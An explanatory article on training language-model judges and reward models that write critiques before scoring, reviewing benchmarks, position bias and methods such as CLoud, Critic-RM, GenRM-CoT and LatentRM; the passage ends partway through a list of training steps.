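# Training language models to judge other models' outputs by writing critiques first

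## What a judge model does and how its accuracy is measured

In research on large language models, a judge is a language model that evaluates models' answers, either by scoring one or by choosing the better of two. A direct-verdict judge outputs only the score or the choice. Other judges first write a critique, which explains what is right and wrong in the answer, and then give a verdict. Since about 2023, researchers have trained models specifically to judge. Many of these models are small, with around 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which makes them practical to run many thousands of times.

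Developers use judges throughout a model's development and use. During training, the judge's score can serve as the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the judge is trained on people's choices between answers. After training, a system can sample several answers to one question and return the one the judge scores highest. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another use, filtering machine-written training data. Developers also rank finished models by having a judge compare the answers they give to open-ended questions.

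Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number with the known result. No such checker exists for an essay or legal advice, and paying people to read everything is slow and expensive. People also make more mistakes as the material gets harder. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers under time pressure cannot reliably check a difficult proof or program, and that they may favour whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. The oversight motive for judges is that if models produce more work, and harder work, than people can check, other models will have to do some of the checking, and those judges will need to be checked too.

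### Three designs

A scalar reward model outputs one number for an answer and no text. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. A developer takes a language model, whose last layer normally assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and substitutes a layer that produces a single number. The training data are preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, one labelled as better. The training objective goes back to a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the chosen answer scores $r_{\text{chosen}}$ and the rejected one $r_{\text{rejected}}$, the model puts the probability that the chosen answer is better at

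$$P = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

and training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training changes the model more on pairs it gets wrong. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4 because only the difference matters, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

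A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions but no special training in judging. The developer puts the question, the answers and the criteria into a prompt and takes the verdict from the generated text. The prompt also determines whether the model reasons before giving its verdict. Tan and colleagues tested one prompt under which the model outputs only its verdict, and another under which it first writes its own solution and analyses both answers.

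A trained generative reward model also gives its evaluation as text, but it has been trained further on the task of judging. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLoud, a hybrid that writes a critique and then uses a scalar layer to turn the prompt, the answer and the critique into a number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls such models semi-scalar.

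A judge model can score one answer at a time (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). Ranking 16 answers takes 16 pointwise scores, or 120 pairwise judgements if the model compares every pair.

Ankner and colleagues hypothesize that writing a critique helps because a scalar reward model otherwise has to do all its reasoning in one forward pass, a single sweep of computation through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, so the model takes the same number of successive steps for a greeting as for a two-page proof. A model that generates text runs a new forward pass for every token, and each pass can use all the text so far. A judge that writes a critique can therefore note a sign error in line 3 of a proof and use that note when it assesses line 4.

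The hypothesis is plausible, but a higher score for a critique-writing judge would not confirm it alone. The critiques used in training often come from a stronger model (for CLoud, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). The smaller judge therefore learns from the stronger model's critiques and also gets extra steps when it judges, so an experiment has to separate the two effects.

### How developers train a judge to write

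Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model to reproduce example texts. For a judge, the examples are critiques that end in verdicts, and training raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. When a stronger model wrote the examples, this is also a form of distillation. Its weakness is that it weights every token equally, so matching a stock phrase counts as much as naming the error.

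Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For a judge, a pair can be two evaluations of the same answers, of which only the preferred one reaches the right verdict. DPO makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It needs no separate reward model, because the quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ replaces the score $r$ in the Bradley–Terry loss. Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the text under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a constant.

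In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own evaluations rather than learning to copy supplied critiques. A program compares each verdict with a known label, and the algorithm makes evaluations that end in a correct verdict more likely. Much of the work on judges since 2025 uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each sampled text against the other samples for the same prompt.

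### What the tests contain

Most results on judge models are percentages from a few public benchmarks, and the same percentage means different things on different benchmarks. The main thing to know about each benchmark is who or what decided the right answers.

Each item in RewardBench is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, in one of four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. In many chat pairs, the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. In code pairs, the chosen program is correct and the rejected one has a bug. In safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful text, unless the request only looks alarming, in which case the chosen answer is a useful reply and the rejected one is a needless refusal.

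Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *RM-Bench* that when a strong model's answer is paired with a weak model's, a judge can pick the right one by recognising the stronger model's style. For most items, their benchmark instead uses two answers from GPT-4o, one of which contains a subtle error. In their example, one scalar reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence. RM-Bench therefore presents every answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares each style of the right answer with each style of the wrong one. "Hard" accuracy is the accuracy on comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

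*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) raises the difficulty in a different way, by making the judge find the one right answer among four in five of its six domains. The source of the label varies by domain. For factual questions, two language models had to agree, independently, on whether an answer was accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people reviewed every mathematics item. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, and a judge scores well there if it ranks all the good answers above the wrong ones without strongly preferring one good answer to another. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

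JudgeBench consists of pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to hard examination, puzzle, mathematics and coding questions. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The source dataset's own checker determined which answers were right, and a second model identified answers that had failed only on formatting.

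*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. PPE Preference measures agreement with the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question and choose between two anonymous models' answers. PPE Correctness measures whether a judge can identify correct answers. It takes questions from five established benchmarks, with 32 answers to each question from the same model, and labels the answers using those benchmarks' checkers.

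| Benchmark | Size | What decided the right answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Strong against weak authors, planted bugs, ratings; human checks | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Programs, agreement between models, people | 25% (one right answer in four) |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, three styles per answer | People, unit tests, known answers | 50% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Checkers of the source datasets | 25% (both orders) |
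| PPE Preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes of Chatbot Arena users | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Checkers of five benchmarks | 50% on pairs |

Best-of-N tests how well a judge selects among answers. A model writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the experimenter measures the quality of the top-scoring one. On questions with a known correct answer, Frick and colleagues plot the share of correct picks as N rises from 1 to 32. This share keeps rising with a good judge, because a larger sample more often contains a right answer, but it can start to fall with a weak one. That happens because a larger sample also more often contains a wrong answer that happens to score well. On open-ended questions, which have no known correct answer, another judge has to grade the pick, so the results also depend on that judge's preferences.

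### Position bias

A pairwise judge's verdict can change when the two answers swap places, which is called position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a trial in which models judged 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The bias persists in some later models, and its size varies widely. On a dataset of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the answer shown second in both orders on 794 pairs, and the answer shown first in both orders on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

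Testing a judge on each pair in only one random order does not reveal position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, does reveal it, but is not comparable to single-order accuracy. Let $p$ be position-consistent accuracy and $f$ the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the order is swapped. When the verdict changes, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so average single-order accuracy is $p + f/2$. A judge that guesses independently each time is right on 50% of single-order pairs but right in both orders on only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer also gets 50% on single orders, but its position-consistent accuracy is zero.

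*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows what has become common practice by using one random order for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and position-consistent accuracy for JudgeBench. It reports that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 54.7% on PPE Correctness and 32.3% on JudgeBench. Each score is only a few points above chance for its metric, although the second looks far worse.

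A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges on JudgeBench and found that their verdicts in the original order matched the label on 47–51% of the pairs that flipped and 60–69% of the pairs that did not, so 31–40% of the stable verdicts were wrong. About 50% is expected for flipped pairs, because exactly one of the two verdicts on each pair is correct. Pointwise judges avoid position bias because they score each answer separately, but they can give both answers the same score and leave the pair undecided.

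### Three meanings of a better judge

Calling one judge better than another can mean that it agrees more with a labeller, detects more real errors, or is more useful as a training reward. Papers easily switch between these meanings, but a judge that improves in one sense may not improve in the others.

PPE Preference measures how often a judge agrees with a labeller. The labeller can also be a reference judge, a stronger model that an experiment treats as ground truth. The labeller limits how high agreement can go. Lambert and colleagues note that this limit was between 60% and 70% on some older sets of human preferences, because the annotators disagreed with one another. GPT-4o, the best single judge in Frick and colleagues' 2024 comparison, matched the Chatbot Arena voters 67.7% of the time, so a score in the low sixties there doesn't necessarily mean the judge is poor. If the labeller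 is biased toward long answers, a judge with the same bias scores higher.

JudgeBench, PPE Correctness and most of RM-Bench test whether a judge can detect real errors. Tan and colleagues put following the instruction before correctness, and argue that style should count only when answers are equal on both. These labels are more reliable than votes, but a checker that looks only at the final option accepts a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. This is one reason why Frick and colleagues dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time. None of these tests grades the critique, so a judge can also score a point while naming an error that doesn't exist.

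How useful a judge is as a training reward depends on the model being trained (the policy) as well as on the judge. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when its reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the policy learns from the gaps between them. If the policy's likely answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, the ranking may be perfect, but training will hardly push the policy towards the best answer. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps can then produce faster improvement. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the same conclusion.

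Direct measurements of whether benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness give mixed results. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2 and used each to pick the best of 16 answers. Benchmark scores and performance on this task had a correlation of 0.87. The same study used 17 models as training rewards. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome best, which is partly to be expected because human votes also measured the outcome. The policy trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model performed about as well as the starting model, and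 much worse than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

Those experiments used reward models that write nothing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between test scores and performance in training for judges that reason in text. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the difference between judges with and without written reasoning in their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, but the policies trained with them still turned out very differently.

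## Training on critiques written in advance

The most direct way to train a judge to write critiques is to collect critiques in advance and fine-tune the judge to reproduce them. Several groups did this in 2024, and their judges beat scalar reward models on the standard tests. In most of these projects, a larger model wrote the critiques, so the gain may come from writing critiques or from the larger model's knowledge.

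### CLoud's training steps

Ankner and colleagues built CLoud from the Llama-3 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took prompts from two public datasets and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then provided the preference labels by choosing the better answer in each pair, and it also wrote a critique of each answer. For the critiques, the researchers told it to analyze in detail whether the answer was helpful, relevant and concise, and not to give numerical scores.

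Training proceeds as follows:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to reproduce the 405B model's critiques, of chosen and rejected answers alike.
2. The fine-tuned model writes its own critique of every answer in the dataset. These replace the 405B model's critiques.
3. The developers add the scalar layer, or reward head, and train it and the rest of the model together on the self-written critiques.

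Call the prompt $x$, the chosen and rejected answers $y^+$ and $y^-$, and their critiques $c^+$ and $c^-$. The loss in step 3 is

$$L = L_{\text{RM}} + \lambda L_{\text{SFT}},$$

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big), \qquad L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p(c^+ \mid x,y^+) - \log p(c^- \mid x,y^-).$$

$L_{\text{RM}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss again, except that the score now depends on the critique as well as the answer. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the two critiques, and it keeps the model from losing its ability to write while it learns to score. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. Of the three values that Ankner and colleagues tried, 1.25 worked best for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model.

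The critiques in step 3 are fixed text, and $L_{\text{SFT}}$ gives the same weight to critiques that led to wrong rankings as to those that led to right ones. The model therefore learns to score well given its critiques, but the loss does not favour critiques that make scoring easier.

For comparison, Ankner and colleagues trained scalar reward models from the same base models on the same answers and labels. CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher at 8B and 5.84 points higher at 70B, and it was higher in all four categories.

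The benefit in best-of-16 selection was smaller. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of ArenaHard's 500 demanding, open-ended prompts, and each judge picked one. The 405B model then compared each pick with an answer from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and chose the winner. CLoud's win rate was higher than the scalar model's by 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 points at 70B. Using the 405B model to choose the winners may have favoured CLoud, since CLoud had trained on far more of that model's output.

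Step 2 improves the judge, even though it replaces good critiques with a weaker model's. Ankner and colleagues tested it by training a version whose reward head was trained on the 405B model's critiques instead. Average accuracy on RewardBench dropped by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B, and the best-of-16 win rate dropped by 3.31 and 1.56 points. At 8B, both drops are larger than CLoud's advantage over the scalar model, which writes no critiques. By subtraction, the 8B judge trained on the 405B model's critiques scored about a point below the scalar model on RewardBench.

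Ankner and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. At test time, the head works from critiques the judge wrote itself, not the 405B model's. A head trained only on the 405B model's critiques has plausibly learned to give them a lot of weight, and an 8B model's critiques should get less. Training on self-written critiques lets the head learn how much to rely on them.

One of the paper's examples shows how little a critique may contribute. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, so $x = 2/x - 1$, which has the solutions 1 and −2, and the right answer is −2. A rejected solution makes a sign error and arrives at −1. The 8B CLoud model's critique calls this solution generally helpful, asks for an introduction to the quadratic formula, and states that −1 is the only valid solution. It is not valid, because one less than twice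 its reciprocal is −3. The critique of the correct solution faults it because some users may not know about negative numbers. The reward head still ranked the pair correctly, scoring the right solution 0.0027 and the wrong one −0.0149, even though the critique of the wrong solution had missed the error.

### Better reasoning or borrowed knowledge

The scalar baseline in these experiments also learned from the 405B model, but only through its labels, one binary choice per pair. CLoud received the same labels plus two written critiques per pair. A critique of a wrong answer can contain the right one or name the rule that the answer broke, so fine-tuning on thousands of critiques may improve a model's grasp of the subject even if it writes none when scoring. Training a scalar model to reproduce the critiques, then having it score answers without writing any, would separate this effect from the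 benefit of writing a critique before scoring, but Ankner and colleagues did not do this.

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), a separate model, the critic, writes a critique of every answer in the training and test sets. The reward model reads the answer and its critique and outputs only a number. This let the researchers change the critic while keeping everything else the same. They tried six critics and three starting models, with about 5,000 preference pairs labelled by people. The table shows some of the results on RewardBench, as percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

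| Reward model built from | Critic | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B (base) | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B (base) | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B (base) | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Command R (35B) | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 |
| Command R (35B) | Command R | 34.9 | 75.0 | 65.3 | 87.9 |
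| Command R (35B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the 7B reward model's accuracy on reasoning by about 20 points. LLaMA2-7B-Chat's critiques lowered accuracy by 11 points on reasoning, 15 on hard chat and 21 on safety. This suggests that the benefit depends on the quality of the critiques rather than on having any analysis to read before scoring. The Chat column deserves little weight because nearly all of its figures are below the 50% that guessing would give, and Ye and colleagues found that accuracy there rose to about 91% with more training data.

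The rows for Command R are the most informative. Its developer, Cohere, had already trained it on a large amount of preference data. When Command R wrote critiques for a reward model built from Command R, the critiques added no outside knowledge, and accuracy fell in three of the four categories. Even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised this reward model's accuracy only on hard chat.

The benefit of critiques also shrank as preference data increased. Ye and colleagues trained reward models from the base version of Command R on up to 200,000 pairs, with and without critiques from Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model. The critiques helped most between 5,000 and 50,000 pairs, and by 200,000 the reward models scored about the same with or without them. Both results fit the view that critiques mostly provide information that a reward model could also learn from enough labels. The number of labels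 needed depends on the critic. A reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 plain pairs, so each pair with a critique was worth at least 40 without.

Ye and colleagues argue that the critiques do more than transfer Command R+'s knowledge to the reward model. They asked Command R+ to score each answer directly from 0 to 10, and treated its accuracy as a ceiling for any model that only copied it. On reasoning, Command R+ gave the right answer the higher score in 6.7% of pairs, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. The 7B reward model that read its critiques reached 69.9%. But this ceiling is probably much too low. Guessing would get 50%, so Command R+ most likely gave both answers the same score in most pairs, which counts as a failure. A critic can give two answers 8 out of 10 and still describe a mistake in one of them, which a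 reward model can then use.

A judge that learns from critiques without a larger teacher would answer the objection better. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, built one, called Critic-RM, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model writes ten critiques of each answer and ends each with a score from 1 to 10. The method discards a pair of answers unless the one labelled as better has the higher average score. The same model then grades the surviving critiques, and the two best for each answer go into the training set. In a variant, the model merges the critiques into summaries instead.

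Training takes two passes through the data. In the first, the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, the weight shifts gradually from writing to scoring, until scoring has 90% of it. Training follows this schedule because language models benefit from seeing many different critiques, whereas reward models tend to overfit if they train on the same preference pairs more than once.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the rival methods using the same preference pairs and the same 70B model. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored 86.4%, a reward model that reads critiques, as in Ye and colleagues' design, scored 87.3%, and CLoud scored 87.6%. Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranked critiques. The paper's headline gain of 3.7% to 7.3% is relative and combines comparisons with two baselines. Against the scalar model, the gain is 3.7% to 4.7%, or 3.2 to 4.1 percentage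 points. The 7.3% figure comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which was prompted to act as a judge but not trained to do so.

In this comparison CLoud beat a scalar model by 1.2 points, far less than the 5.84 points that Ankner and colleagues measured at the same size. Part of the difference may come from the starting model. The original CLoud started from a base model, while Yu and colleagues started from one that had already been through instruction and preference training. Critiques also helped such models least in Ye and colleagues' experiments. In addition, Yu and colleagues ran this version of CLoud to compare it with their own method.

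Critic-RM's gain of 3 to 4 points is good evidence that borrowed knowledge is not the whole explanation. However, the filter removes entire pairs, some of which probably had wrong labels. The paper says that the baselines used the same preference pairs, but does not make clear whether they used them before or after filtering. If before, cleaner data could explain part of the gain. Leaving the filter out did lower Critic-RM's accuracy, especially on hard chat. Critic-RM's two variants also beat the scalar model on CrossEval, a benchmark outside the training distribution, averaging 73.0% and 74.7% against 70.1%.

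All of this comes from a single 70B model. Yu and colleagues note that the method needs a model that can already write reasonable critiques. They did not test it on an 8B model, which would give the filter worse critiques to choose from.

### A verdict read from the word "Yes"

Developers can control the quality of training critiques more tightly in mathematics, because a program can check whether a solution reached the right answer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used such checks to train small judges from Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They call the method GenRM-CoT, where CoT stands for chain of thought, or reasoning written out step by step.

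GenRM-CoT has no reward head. The judge reads a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, writes a check $v$ that goes through the solution line by line, and then meets the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, I).$$

Using the probability instead of the word gives a graded score, which best-of-N needs to rank several solutions that all look correct. By default, the judge writes 32 checks of each solution and averages the resulting probabilities, so one bad check has less effect on the score.

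Training is plain supervised fine-tuning on checks that end in the correct "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues also train the model to write correct solutions, giving this second task a weight of about a quarter to a third. This improved the judging on every task, presumably because knowing how to solve a problem helps the model spot errors. Giving solution writing too much weight made the judging worse.

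When a model grades solutions without help, keeping only the checks with correct verdicts still lets through bad reasoning. There are only two possible verdicts, so a check with worthless reasoning gets the right one half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution while it wrote each check, then kept the checks with correct verdicts. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer. Because the program that compared final answers was sometimes wrong, they also dropped a solution unless more than half of its checks agreed with the program's result.

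Gemini gets the reference solution when it writes the checks. The Gemma judge never gets it, in training or in use, so it has to learn to find errors from only the problem and the solution being judged. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on grade-school problems, a 7B judge reached 91.7% in best-of-16 when trained on checks written with a reference, and 87.8% when trained on checks written without one.

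They illustrate the result with a problem about a man called Tim, who replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Netflix costs $10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. The bundle costs $20 × 0.8 = $16, so his new total is $26 and he saves $34. The solution under review prices the bundle at $10 × 0.8 = $8, as if $10 covered both services, which makes the total $18 and the saving $42. Every later line follows correctly from this mistake, and the result looks reasonable. The scalar verifier gave the solution 0.999, where 1 means certainly correct. GenRM-CoT recalculated the price of the bundle, marked that step as incorrect, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

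The contrast is less stark in another example, where a solution simplifies $-1 + \frac{3}{2}(x-8)$ to $\frac{3}{2}x - \frac{23}{2}$, when the constant should be −13. The scalar verifier gave it 0.827 and GenRM-CoT gave it 0.438, which is correctly below one half, but only slightly.

The headline results compare best-of-N selection by GenRM-CoT with a single answer from the model that wrote the solutions, so they include the full gain from having 16 or 32 attempts to choose from.

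- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% with one attempt. When a 9B GenRM-CoT judge picked from 16 attempts, the figure was 93.4%.
- In two tasks with short word lists, the solver has to sort the words or join their last letters. Gemma-2B got 5% right with one attempt, and 45.3% when a 2B judge picked from 32. The judges had trained on lists of two to four words, and the test lists had five or six.
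- MATH consists of high-school competition problems. The judge had trained only on grade-school problems, and still raised the share of solved problems from 28% to 44.6% by picking from 32 attempts.

A trained scalar verifier also chooses well among many attempts, so comparing GenRM-CoT with that verifier shows what the written checks add. For these tasks, the paper compares how many attempts each needs. GenRM-CoT matched the scalar verifier's best result with 1.2 times fewer attempts on GSM8K, 1.5 times fewer on the word lists and 6.4 times fewer on MATH, where it needed about 5 attempts instead of 32.

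Zhang and colleagues report both judges' accuracy on the mathematics parts of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Here too, the judges had trained only on grade-school problems.

| MMLU exam | One attempt | Scalar verifier picks | GenRM-CoT picks | Gap between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 points |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 points |
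| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 points |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 points |

On high-school mathematics, the scalar verifier accounts for 22.6 of the 23.9 points gained over a single attempt. The written checks matter more as the problems move away from the training data, and in college mathematics they account for over a third of the total gain. This fits the MATH result. A scalar verifier can learn what correct grade-school solutions tend to look like, which helps less on unfamiliar material, while a judge that recalculates each step can still use the same method there.

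Zhang and colleagues also trained a direct-verdict version, which answers "Yes" or "No" without writing a check. It performed about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. Replacing the reward head with a one-word verdict therefore changes little by itself, and most of the improvement comes from the written checks.

The objection about borrowed knowledge also applies here, because only the judge that writes critiques had Gemini's checks to learn from. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model writing the checks did not need to be stronger than the one that wrote the solutions, and they used Gemini 1.0 Pro for both. But Gemini 1.0 Pro was stronger than the Gemma models they trained. The Gemma judges outperformed Gemini 1.0 Pro when it judged the same solutions without extra training, so they cannot simply have inherited its skill as a judge. However, Gemini could see a reference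 solution when it wrote the checks, and the Gemma judges gained some of that advantage by training on them.

For the word-list tasks, a short program wrote the training checks instead of a larger model. It went through each list and checked, for example, whether two neighbouring words were in the right order. GenRM-CoT performed almost as well as a perfect judge on these tasks. The checks still contained more information than the labels, because they spelled out the whole procedure for judging a list, while the scalar verifier had to learn it from right and wrong examples. The judge gained a method that it could only carry out by writing, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

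### Training the critique and the score together

All these methods decide what a good critique is before the judge learns to score. CLoud takes its critiques from a larger model, Critic-RM filters them by their agreement with the labels, and GenRM-CoT filters them by the final verdict. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, object that a critique can pass such filters and still do little to help the part of the judge that produces the score. They also point out that training keeps changing the model, so the critiques it would write drift away from those in the dataset, even if it wrote the stored ones itself. The CLoud ablation suggests that such a mismatch can considerably hurt the judge's performance.

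The LatentRM method uses two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy, the writer, reads a prompt with all its candidate answers, sets out criteria, evaluates each answer and gives it a mark out of ten. The other copy, the scorer, reads the same material plus the writer's evaluation and uses a reward head to output a number for each answer, and only these numbers count as the result.

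If $z$ is the writer's evaluation and $y$ the known ranking of the answers, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\varphi(y \mid x, z)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the writer's parameters and $\varphi$ for the scorer's. The probability $p_\varphi$ comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. For each prompt the writer produces eight evaluations. The scorer reads each one, and the log-probability that it then gives to the correct ranking becomes the reward for that evaluation. The algorithm subtracts the average reward for the prompt, makes evaluations above the average more likely, and makes those below it less likely. In the same step, the scorer trains on these fresh evaluations to give the correct ranking a higher probability.

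For example, if the scorer gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 after reading one evaluation of a pair of answers and 0.6 after reading another, the rewards are log 0.9 = −0.11 and log 0.6 = −0.51, with an average of −0.31. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce the first evaluation and less likely to produce the second, each with a weight of 0.20, the difference between its reward and the average. The marks out of ten in the text don't directly affect the reward, so an evaluation with the wrong marks can still get a high reward if it gives the scorer useful evidence.

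Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with judges built from the same 4B model and about 43,000 of the same training examples. Like LatentRM, one baseline has a writer and a scorer, but it gives them separate goals and rewards the writer when its own marks match the known ranking. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
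| Generative reward model, before training | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Generative reward model, trained | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| Writer and scorer with separate goals | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

LatentRM beat the scalar model by 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 6.3 on PPE Correctness without critiques from a larger model. This is the best answer so far to the objection about borrowed knowledge, and it comes from a small model. On RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right answer has the more elaborate style, LatentRM scored 3.2 points lower than the scalar model, but on the hard ones it scored 19.7 points higher. The scalar model seems to have relied on style, which helped it on easy comparisons and misled it on hard ones.

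However, the comparison is not quite even. LatentRM sees all the candidates side by side, while the scalar model scores each answer on its own, so some of LatentRM's advantage may come from comparing answers rather than writing about them. LatentRM also runs two models instead of one. The scalar model still did better on some tasks, including safety questions in Lee and colleagues' own test set and the part of PPE Correctness that checks whether answers follow precise instructions (64.1% against 55.4%).

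The shared goal, LatentRM's new idea, improved on separate goals by only 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE Correctness. Lee and colleagues trained each judge with only one random seed, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. Most of the improvement appeared once a scorer could read freshly written evaluations, regardless of how the writer was rewarded. On PPE Correctness, that arrangement scored about 8 points higher than the trained generative model, whose verdicts come only from the marks it writes in its text.

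Lee and colleagues also trained a 4B policy with each judge as the reward. They then had a larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, compare the policies' answers, and corrected the results for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model, 56.9% against the policy before training, and 52.0% against the one trained with the judge that had separate goals.

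## Training on the judge's own filtered judgements

LatentRM learns from evaluations that it writes during training. An older, simpler procedure also trains a judge on its own evaluations, using only sampling, a filter and supervised fine-tuning. It needs pairs of answers labelled with which is better, but nobody has to supply critiques. It adapts the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own correct solutions.

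One round has four steps:

1. The judge reads a pair and writes several judgements of it, each consisting of some reasoning and a verdict. Because sampling is random, the judgements differ.
2. A program compares each verdict with the known label and discards the judgements that got it wrong. This is called rejection sampling.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge on the judgements that remain.
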